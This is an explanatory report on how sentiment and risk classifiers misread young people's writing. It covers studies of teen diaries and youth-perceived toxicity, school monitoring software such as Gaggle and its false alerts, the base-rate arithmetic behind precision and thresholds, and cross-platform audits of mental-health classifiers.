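Nobody did well, even though the question was about the post, so mood tags don't fully explain the gap between writers and readers. Some of the gap comes from the long list of options, since a reader who picks "joy" where the writer picked "excitement" gets no credit. A low F1 score here is therefore a poor measure of how often readers mistook a happy post for an unhappy one.

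Some writers marked emotions in posts that had no strong emotional wording, such as one who chose love, excitement and optimism for a post introducing a pet dove called Toki. Others chose "neutral" for posts with obvious emotional cues, so writers' labels are noisy too.

Readers similar to the writer had a small advantage. It was much less striking than the differences between ingroup and outgroup annotators on African American English, perhaps because people who share an age group, gender and race don't necessarily share a dialect or a circle of friends.

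A writer's longer-term condition is an even worse guide to the tone of a post. Sharma and Sirts compared 1,316 Reddit users who said they had a diagnosis of depression with the same number of other users. The share of posts their classifier labelled negative was 6 percentage points higher for the depressed users, but the share it labelled positive was also 4 points higher. Among posts about animals, it labelled 28% of the depressed users' posts positive, compared with 19% of the others'. The comparison is imperfect because the depressed users wrote longer posts, which leave more room for both positive and negative feeling. It is still a good reason not to assume that a positive label on a depressed person's post is an error.

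Readers can also underestimate negative feelings. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) reports that writers rated negative emojis about a quarter of a standard deviation more negatively than readers did, while ratings of positive emojis hardly differed. The gap was widest for the pouting face. A classifier trained on readers' labels would rate posts with negative emojis as milder than their writers meant them.

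The objection is serious for the TalkLife study if its error rates are used to estimate how often a classifier misreads the words. Those rates include posts whose words don't match the tag, so they overstate misreading. The objection is weaker against the gender gap, because mismatched tags can produce that gap only if men's words match their tags less often than women's do.

The "furious" tag has three times the bias attribution factor of "angry", although the words mean nearly the same, so the way people use the tags seems to matter. A researcher charting moods would undercount men's feelings whatever the reason. But a developer needs to know the reason, because retraining can't recover a feeling that the writer left out of the text.

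A follow-up study could separate the two explanations with fairly little effort by showing a few thousand of the valence errors, without their tags, to readers of each writer's age and background. If the readers agree with the writer's tag, the classifier misread the post. If they agree with the classifier, the words probably didn't convey the feeling.

### Diary entries by 97 adolescents

A diary study of teenagers avoids some of these problems because the participants rated their own feelings. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, followed 97 adolescents in the Boston area, with an average age of 16. Over several weeks, an app asked them up to four times a day to rate how sad, nervous and angry they felt, from 0 to 4, and to write briefly about what they had been thinking and the best and worst moments since the last survey.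 This produced 7,680 entries.

These texts are answers to a researcher's questions, not social media posts, and Fisher and colleagues say the results may not carry over to posts. The teenagers were not writing for friends, so they probably used less slang, teasing and irony. Every set of answers also covers a good moment and a bad one, because the questions ask for both. The sample included many teenagers with a reduced ability to feel pleasure, and 22% had major depression.

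The researchers tried to predict the ratings from the text, using scores from VADER and the LIWC word list, the topics of the entries, and GPT-4's ratings of each emotion. They built one model for the whole group and a separate model for each teenager. The table shows the results for overall negative feeling with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for.

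| Model | Scored on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One model for the group | All entries together | 0.38 |
| One model for the group | Each teenager separately | 0.10 on average |
| A model for each teenager | Each teenager separately | 0.10 on average |

The drop from 0.38 to 0.10 is the main finding, and an invented example shows how it can happen. A girl rates her sadness 2, 3 and 4 on three days, and a boy rates his 0, 1 and 2. The model predicts 3 for her and 1 for him every day. Across all six entries, R² is 0.60, because the model correctly predicts more sadness for her than for him. But it explains none of the day-to-day change in either teenager's ratings, because its prediction for each of them stays the same.

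The other emotions and the other prediction method gave similar results, with R² between 0.11 and 0.38 for the group and between 0.06 and 0.11 within individuals. Individual teenagers also differed widely from the averages. For overall negative feeling, the group model explained none of the variation in some teenagers and 41% in one.

The one advantage of personal models was that their predictions were closer to the actual ratings, with a typical error for negative feeling of 0.47 points, compared with 0.52 for the group model. In the personal models, the topics linked to feeling worse also differed between participants, with one feeling worse when writing about family, another about the past and a third about work. A classifier with fixed links between words and feelings can't account for these differences.

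Fisher and colleagues report more optimistic results when they choose the best model for each teenager, with predictions correlating significantly with the real ratings for 91 to 95% of participants. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose each model from a long list after seeing how all of them performed. If a dozen unrelated models each had a 5% chance of fitting someone by luck, 46% of participants would have at least one apparent success. The models in the study overlapped, so luck has a smaller effect than that, but it must explain some of the successes.

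GPT-4 tracked rises and falls in the teenagers' ratings about as well as the combined models did, without training on these teenagers. Its ratings were further from the teenagers' own, with a typical error of 0.85 points. Part of this error may come from the prompt, which asked GPT-4 for a rating from 1 to 5 while the teenagers used 0 to 4. Unless the ratings were converted to the same scale, a perfect answer would have been one point too high.

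The study measured only negative feelings and did not count how often a tool mistook a happy entry for an unhappy one. Its results suggest that a tool can describe a group of teenagers reasonably well and still be unreliable for telling whether one of them is having a bad week.

### Messages that young people find toxic

In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked young readers instead of writers. They recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and collected messages in Chinese that the participants found toxic but adults did not. Toxic meant rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a conversation.

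The messages came from two sources. Participants sent in hurtful messages they had received, and three of the researchers, all adults, kept the 1,794 they considered harmless. Each participant also read 300 texts that adult annotators had marked as harmless for public datasets. In total, participants flagged 3,298 of these texts as toxic, about one in six if everyone finished the task.

One of the disputed remarks was "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not". Its wording is not insulting, but a student who has just failed an exam would probably take it as an insult. Another was "You're playing really variously!", which the researchers describe as a joke between friends but rude from a stranger.

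The study had no control group, so it does not show that adults miss a sixth of what hurts young people. Only one participant read each of the 300 texts, whereas teams of annotators produced the public labels. Another adult reading alone might also have flagged a fair number. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between individuals rather than between generations.

The researchers then tested how well existing tools could separate these messages from ones that both age groups considered harmless.

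| Tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 44% |
| Five fine-tuned transformers | 57–61% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 61% |
| GPT-4o, given details of the reader and the message | 68% |
| GPT-4o, given the same details and some examples | 70% |
| GLM-4 (a Chinese model), given the details and fine-tuned | 73% |

These are poor results. One of the transformers flagged 99% of the toxic messages, but only because it flagged nearly every message, which was enough to score 57%. The models are also well behind today's, so a current one might do better.

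The false alarms are more relevant to sentiment errors. Most of the harmless messages that GPT-4o wrongly called toxic were jokes, opinions or venting. One example is "Great, been crawling around in the shadows for a long time". The researchers did not publish the rate for jokes alone.

Giving GLM-4 more details about the young reader also had a drawback. When it rated how harmful each toxic message was, it placed 1,275 low-risk messages in a higher category, up from 1,170 without the extra details. It seems to have rated some messages as more harmful because the reader was young.

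Participants' relationships with the sender also affected their judgements, but one reported finding is doubtful. The researchers say that young people were less likely to call a message toxic if it came from a friend or relative than if it came from a stranger. As they describe the data, though, participants had submitted every message from a friend because it was toxic, while all the harmless messages came from public datasets and were treated as coming from strangers. This should make friends' messages seem more toxic than strangers', the opposite of what the researchers report. Among the messages they did find toxic, participants considered those from family members the most harmful, and this finding doesn't have the same problem.

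The study looked for disagreement in only one direction. The researchers collected no messages that adults consider hostile and young people consider friendly, so the study does not estimate how often a classifier trained on adults' labels would mistake a joke for anger. They do cite earlier work that found disagreement in this direction, with teenagers dismissing as "drama" what adults called bullying.

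Toxicity also differs from sentiment. A father who tells his daughter that he criticises her for her own good may mean it lovingly, and she may still find it hurtful. Readers who label such a message can correctly identify the harm but misjudge the writer's feelings.

### The missing evidence on age

No published study appears to measure how often sentiment classifiers misread posts by writers of different ages, which is a serious gap for any claim about young people. Smirnov and colleagues analysed the TalkLife posts only by gender.

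Many of those posts probably come from young people. *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* (Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova, 2021) describes TalkLife as designed for them. The 268 users in its survey, conducted in 2018 and 2019, were aged 13 to 38, with a median age of 19. All of them had posted about self-injury, so their ages may not be typical of TalkLife users.

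The *TalkLife* page on the European Union's Better Internet for Kids website gives the platform's minimum age as 16. Either the rule was different when the youngest participants joined or they ignored it.

Other datasets have part of what a test would need. Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited writers in three age groups, the youngest aged 18 to 27, but had too few posts to compare the groups. Chang, Patel and Razi (2026), in *Adolescence to Adulthood Online*, collected 443,856 Reddit posts by people who had stated an age between 11 and 24. Reddit users don't tag their posts with a mood, so these posts have no mood labels from their writers. Stated ages aren't fully reliable either, and the researchers removed 145 accounts whose ages were inconsistent.

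Asking a language model to guess the missing ages would not be reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could match a 17-year-old's answer to one of three writers. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 33 of 36 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40, and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. The weaker models mostly attributed the formal, careful answer to a 28-year-old. The test used a single piece of writing, so it shows only that such mistakes happen.

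Guessing writers' ages from their text would also distort the comparison. A model that treats formal writing as a sign of adulthood would count teenagers who write formally as adults and leave heavy slang users in the young group. The sentiment classifier's error rates would then differ between the groups because of slang, whatever the writers' real ages.

TalkLife is the best place for a proper test, if the company holds its users' ages and is willing to license them. Researchers could take posts tagged "happy", "excited" or "loving" and compare how often a classifier labels them negative for writers under 20 and for writers over 30. They would need about 3,800 posts from each age group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 12%, and more if a few people wrote many of the posts. Smirnov and colleagues had a dataset of 1.7 million posts.

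## Distress screening and school monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what pupils write for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. These programs classify risk rather than sentiment, so they can correctly ignore a sad message and flag a calm one. Like sentiment classifiers, though, they have trouble with jokes and exaggeration. A program that receives only the words can flag "I'm going to kill him" as a threat when the pupil is talking about a friend who gave away the end of a film. A false alarm sends the pupil's name to an adult who can punish them.

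### What the software scans and who gets the alerts

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. Twelve scan private communications such as emails and documents on school accounts, eleven scan web searches and browsing, and seven scan social media. Twelve say they monitor pupils around the clock, so a teenager whose only computer is a school laptop has less privacy than a classmate who owns a computer.

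Bark's free tool for schools covered more than 5 million children, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021). It scanned English and Spanish content in Gmail, Google Drive and Chrome browsing on school accounts and devices, but nothing on personal devices.

Ten of the 14 companies say they use AI to pick out worrying content, and only six say a team of people checks what the software finds. School staff then receive an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged text. Two companies also have their own crisis staff, who may call the police at their own discretion. All this comes from the companies' marketing, and the researchers did not test the software.

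Gaggle, one of the best-known products, serves about 1,500 school districts, according to Pique Newsmagazine's 2025 summary of an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*. It saves a screenshot of whatever set off each alert, so even a false alert can leave a lasting record. A district in Washington State accidentally gave the reporters links to nearly 3,500 unredacted documents that had no password protection, and in some of them pupils had written about suicide attempts.

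### Alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Companies keep their false alert figures private, so the best numbers come from a single district. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used a public records request to get data from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

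These figures do not give a false alarm rate, because nobody published how many messages Gaggle scanned. They also don't cover the emergencies it missed. The verdicts came from officials rather than the pupils themselves, so some jokes may have counted as real concerns.

Gaggle also deleted photography students' pictures from their school accounts after mistakenly detecting nudity. Students who still had copies showed the principal's office the error, and the district says it later adjusted the settings. Another student told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health".

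Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the scanning violated their rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. The Budget (2025), the newspaper of Lawrence High School, reports that the complaint lists art and journalism that the software flagged and seized. The district had let its Gaggle contract lapse before the lawsuit. It had signed the contract in 2023 for $162,000, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

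The district switched to another monitoring product, ManagedMethods, and says it needs such software to comply with child-protection law. When students asked for records about the switch, the district failed to answer in time. A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that this broke state law, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. The newspaper later reported that the district has to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal costs. The records ruling did not decide whether the scanning itself was lawful.

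### Which false alarms come from joking

The clearest case of a joke with serious consequences happened in Tennessee in August 2023. A 13-year-old girl was chatting through her school account with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that they would kill all the Mexicans. The software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother told Lurye that officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

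Her mother blamed software that picks up words without looking at context, which explains the alert but not the arrest. The girl's sentence reads as a threat, and most schools would want an adult to look at it. That adult could have read the earlier messages or asked her about it, but Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

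Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which is to catch problems before they reach the police. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but a company that sells alerts in a state with such a law can predict that some of them will reach the police.

Other examples have little to do with humour. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites public records showing that pupils were flagged for visiting web pages with ordinary reading material. The newsletter Deepfake Watch mentions a pupil who wrote "gonna die" after a fitness test. The table sorts the known cases by cause.

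| What the software flagged | Why the alert was unfounded |
|---|---|
| The Tennessee girl's remark about Thursday | Joke |
| "Gonna die", after running a fitness test in Crocs | Exaggeration |
| Photography students' pictures in Lawrence | Mistaken detection of nudity |
| A college essay containing "mental health" | Sensitive topic in schoolwork |
| More than 200 pieces of homework in Lawrence | Schoolwork |
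| Pages with the Book of Genesis, *Romeo and Juliet* or writing about Martin Luther King Jr. | Ordinary reading |

Only the Tennessee remark and the Crocs message show software misclassifying young people's jokes, and neither contains a slang word with a changed meaning. About 600 of Lawrence's unfounded alerts have no published cause, and jokes may account for many of them. Slang plausibly causes many false alerts in schools, but nobody has published a count.

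### The case for monitoring

The best argument for these tools is that many young people hide their distress. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts had never told a parent. They surveyed 217 parents who had recently received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's phone. For 32% of the parents, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk, and 72% said it brought them closer to their child.

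The survey cannot show how often the alerts were right. MMGuardian makes them deliberately sensitive, and Burke and colleagues acknowledge that slang or messages about someone else set off some of them. The researchers invited only parents whom the alert had worried, but 73 of the 290 who completed most of the survey said they had felt no concern, and the results exclude them.

School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A spokesperson for Lightspeed, a rival product, says it helps understaffed schools act early instead of punishing pupils later. In Polk County, Florida, officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation.

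That is about one alert in seven, so the software evidently found some pupils whom adults considered in danger. The figure doesn't show that the hospital stays helped. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

Research lacks a comparison of similar schools with and without monitoring, using outcomes such as suicide attempts. O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether the tools work. The gap extends beyond schools. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that few proposed safeguards had been tested. When researchers did test one, they often measured its technical performance rather than whether it protected anyone.

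### Why good classifiers still produce mostly false alerts

Real emergencies are rare, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose pupils write 10,000 messages, 20 of them in a real emergency, and the software catches 18 of those 20 (90%). The other 9,980 messages are harmless.

| False alarm rate | False alerts | All alerts | Alerts that are real (precision) |
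|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 20 | 38 | 47% |
| 1% | about 100 | 118 | 15% |
| 2.5% | about 250 | 268 | 7% |

With *p* as the share of messages that are emergencies, *r* as the share of emergencies caught and *f* as the false alarm rate, the precision is:

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

At a 1% false alarm rate, the classifier is 99% accurate, but 85% of its alerts are wrong.

By this standard, Lawrence's result of about one alert in three worth attention isn't bad. If pupils there had written a million messages and documents in those ten months (an invented number), 800 false alerts would mean a false alarm rate of only 0.08%.

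The same arithmetic applies to fairness between groups. If the 1% and 2.5% rates belonged to two equally large groups of pupils with equally many emergencies, staff would needlessly question about 150 more pupils from one group than from the other. The ratio between these rates is similar to the one for false anger in the Los Angeles tweets. O'Daffer and colleagues list a higher number of false alerts for Black pupils as a possible harm, but no published test of school software has measured such a gap.

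### Do the models work on other platforms?

A school also needs to know whether a classifier works on the kind of text its pupils write. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, audited how well four BERT-type models work on text from different sources. They fine-tuned the models on 35,556 posts from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, labelled "normal", "depression", "anxiety" or "stress", and then tested them on other posts from the same collection, on 6,257 Reddit comments and on 2,883 tweets.

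The audit's main measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random post with a given label higher than a random post without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Test posts | AUC | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Reddit | 0.64–0.70 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Twitter | 0.60–0.61 | 0.28–0.32 |

The models labeled between 41% and 47% of the tweets correctly. A program that labeled every tweet "normal" would have been right 44% of the time.

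Pall and Yadav also measured fairness, treating platforms as the groups. A classifier meets **equalised odds** when its miss rate and its false alarm rate are each the same for every group. The **equalised odds difference** measures how far it falls short, and a common version takes the larger of the gaps between groups in those two rates. In the example above, the classifier catches 90% of emergencies in both groups of pupils, so the miss rates are equal. The false alarm rates differ by 1.5 percentage points, so the equalised odds difference is 0.015. Although this value is small, one group receives two and a half times as many false alerts, so the measure needs careful interpretation when the event is rare.

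The audit's version compares only the share of cases caught and ignores false alarms, so it would give those two groups a perfect score of 0. The largest gaps in the audit were between 0.75 and 0.83. For depression, the share of cases that two models caught was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on Kaggle, so they caught at most 17% of the Reddit comments labelled "depression".

This may not mean that they missed depressed people. The Reddit comments and tweets came with emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted into the four mental health labels. Sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became "depression", and anger became "stress". A Reddit comment expressing regret about a missed concert would therefore be labeled "depression". A model that labeled it "normal" would arguably be right, but the audit would count that as a miss.

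Pall and Yadav attribute the drop in performance to the language of the platforms, because performance fell by similar amounts when they grouped the labels in three other ways. But every grouping still counts disappointment as a sign of mental illness, so the labels could still be the cause. They accept in their limitations section that separating the two explanations would require human clinical labels on Reddit and Twitter posts.

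Other results from Pall and Yadav suggest that the labels matter a lot. One model had already learned to name emotions in the same Reddit collection, so it was familiar with the language, but its AUC there was only 0.70. After more training on 625 of the comments with the converted labels, its AUC rose to 0.93. Another model that had learned to name emotions went from 0.61 to 0.96 on the tweets after training on 286 of them. Gains from so few examples seem more likely to come from learning what a label now means than from learning a new way of writing, though Pall and Yadav ran each experiment once.

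The language also differs. The Kaggle posts average 118 words, against 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets, and the models received only the opening part of most long posts. Both causes probably contribute, but the audit doesn't show how much each does. It also didn't test large language models or compare writers by age or dialect. The practical lesson for a school is to check a classifier on its own pupils' messages, using labels that match what the school needs to identify.

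### Danger that the software misses

Software can also miss danger when a message sounds friendly or ordinary. The 2025 study of Generation Alpha expressions such as "you ate that up" also tested whether language models recognise when an expression signals harm. Mehta and Giunchiglia write that "are you fr" ("are you serious") began as a real question but can now be used to dismiss or belittle someone. A bully who uses it can claim to have meant it sincerely. Calling someone an "NPC", after the background characters in video games, can also be bullying.

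The researchers also worry that children this age avoid asking for help because they expect adults not to understand. The study's comparison between the models and children is not very convincing, because the children tested may have helped to define the correct answers. The researchers held focus groups with 24 children aged 11 to 14 to learn how the expressions work, and later tested 24 children of the same ages on them. Because the study is about harassment, it also does not show how often a model misses a suicidal message written in slang.

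A later study, *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers more kinds of danger, but in conversations with AI chatbots instead of posts. It combines chats collected from 15 people aged 13 to 21 with thousands of exchanges written by language models. It tests safety filters on 2,921 exchanges, 1,852 of which human judges had labelled risky.

| Filter | Risky exchanges caught | Flagged exchanges that were risky |
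|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 5% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 93% |
| Perspective | 23% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 91% |
| Aegis | 45% | 86% |
| YouthSafe, trained on similar exchanges | 89% | 88% |

The risks in the test include bad advice, privacy problems and emotional dependence on a chatbot, which many of these filters were never built to detect. The low figures therefore do not mean that OpenAI's filter misses 95% of suicidal messages.

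YouthSafe's precision was as high as 88% largely because 63% of the exchanges in its test were risky. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 224 of the 1,069 safe exchanges, a false alarm rate of 21%. If only one exchange in a hundred were risky, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

Some messages that signal danger contain no slang. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. In 17 published lists of safety categories, they found 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, and none covered a child reporting that someone else is hurting them.

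Egal and Taskin also wrote five such messages and sent them to six chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that trained child interviewers use, such as an invitation to say more. All six chatbots recognised abuse when a child described it happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret. The sample was small and they scored the replies themselves, but the pattern fits what a classifier that searches for alarming words would miss.

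They don't recommend simply building a more sensitive detector. Children often complain that a parent yelled at them, so it would overwhelm reviewers with ordinary complaints. An automatic message to the parents could also alert the person who is hurting the child.

### Setting the threshold

A risk classifier usually gives each message a score, and someone decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. That cut-off is the threshold. Lowering it catches more emergencies and produces more false alerts. In an invented example with the same 10,000 messages, three thresholds could give these results:

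| Threshold | Emergencies caught (of 20) | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 500 | 4% |

Lowering the alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 identifies eight more pupils in danger and adds 85 false alerts, which many schools would accept. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 identifies one more pupil and adds another 400 false alerts.

Whether the extra alerts are worth it depends on what happens to the pupils concerned. Let *B* be the benefit of catching a real emergency, *C* the harm done by a false alert, and *p* the probability that a message is real. An alert does more good than harm, on average, when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

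*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a false alert leads to a short talk with a counsellor, *C* might be 1 and *B* 100, so the school should follow up any alert with more than about a 1% chance of being real. If a false alert leads to an arrest, *C* might be 50, and the threshold should be about 33%. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* exactly, but a threshold suitable for sending a student to a counsellor is far too low for involving the police. Tennessee's reporting law in effect applied the counselling threshold to arrests, and police who misread young people's posts in Chicago and New York caused similar harm.

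The rule also requires scores that work as real probabilities. In the cross-platform audit, the models' confidence on tweets was off by about 50 percentage points on average. Pall and Yadav corrected most of this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number before the softmax step. Dividing the three raw scores for "this song is sick" by 4 would lower the probability of "negative" from 63% to 41%, but "negative" would still be the most likely label. Temperature scaling makes a threshold more meaningful, but it doesn't help the model distinguish jokes from despair.

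Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks messages badly either. Yu and colleagues also calculated a single score that summarises precision across all thresholds. A program that scored their test exchanges at random would get about 0.63, because 63% of them were risky. Perspective got 0.67 and YouthSafe 0.94, so Perspective would be of little use on these exchanges at any threshold.

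An easier improvement is to ask the pupil whether an alert is correct, which reduces the harm of false alerts. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that tells the pupil when it detects possible danger and asks whether it is right. A pupil who confirms a severe problem gets a crisis line number and help with a safety plan, and the school receives an alert. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

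The Tennessee girl could have cleared up her remark this way in a minute. But a pupil who is afraid or determined could also answer no. Twenty-four hours is a long time in a real emergency, so the clinician would have to check the most alarming messages much faster. Schools that adopt this method should count how often pupils answer no and the clinician agrees, to get the false alert figures that monitoring companies keep private.
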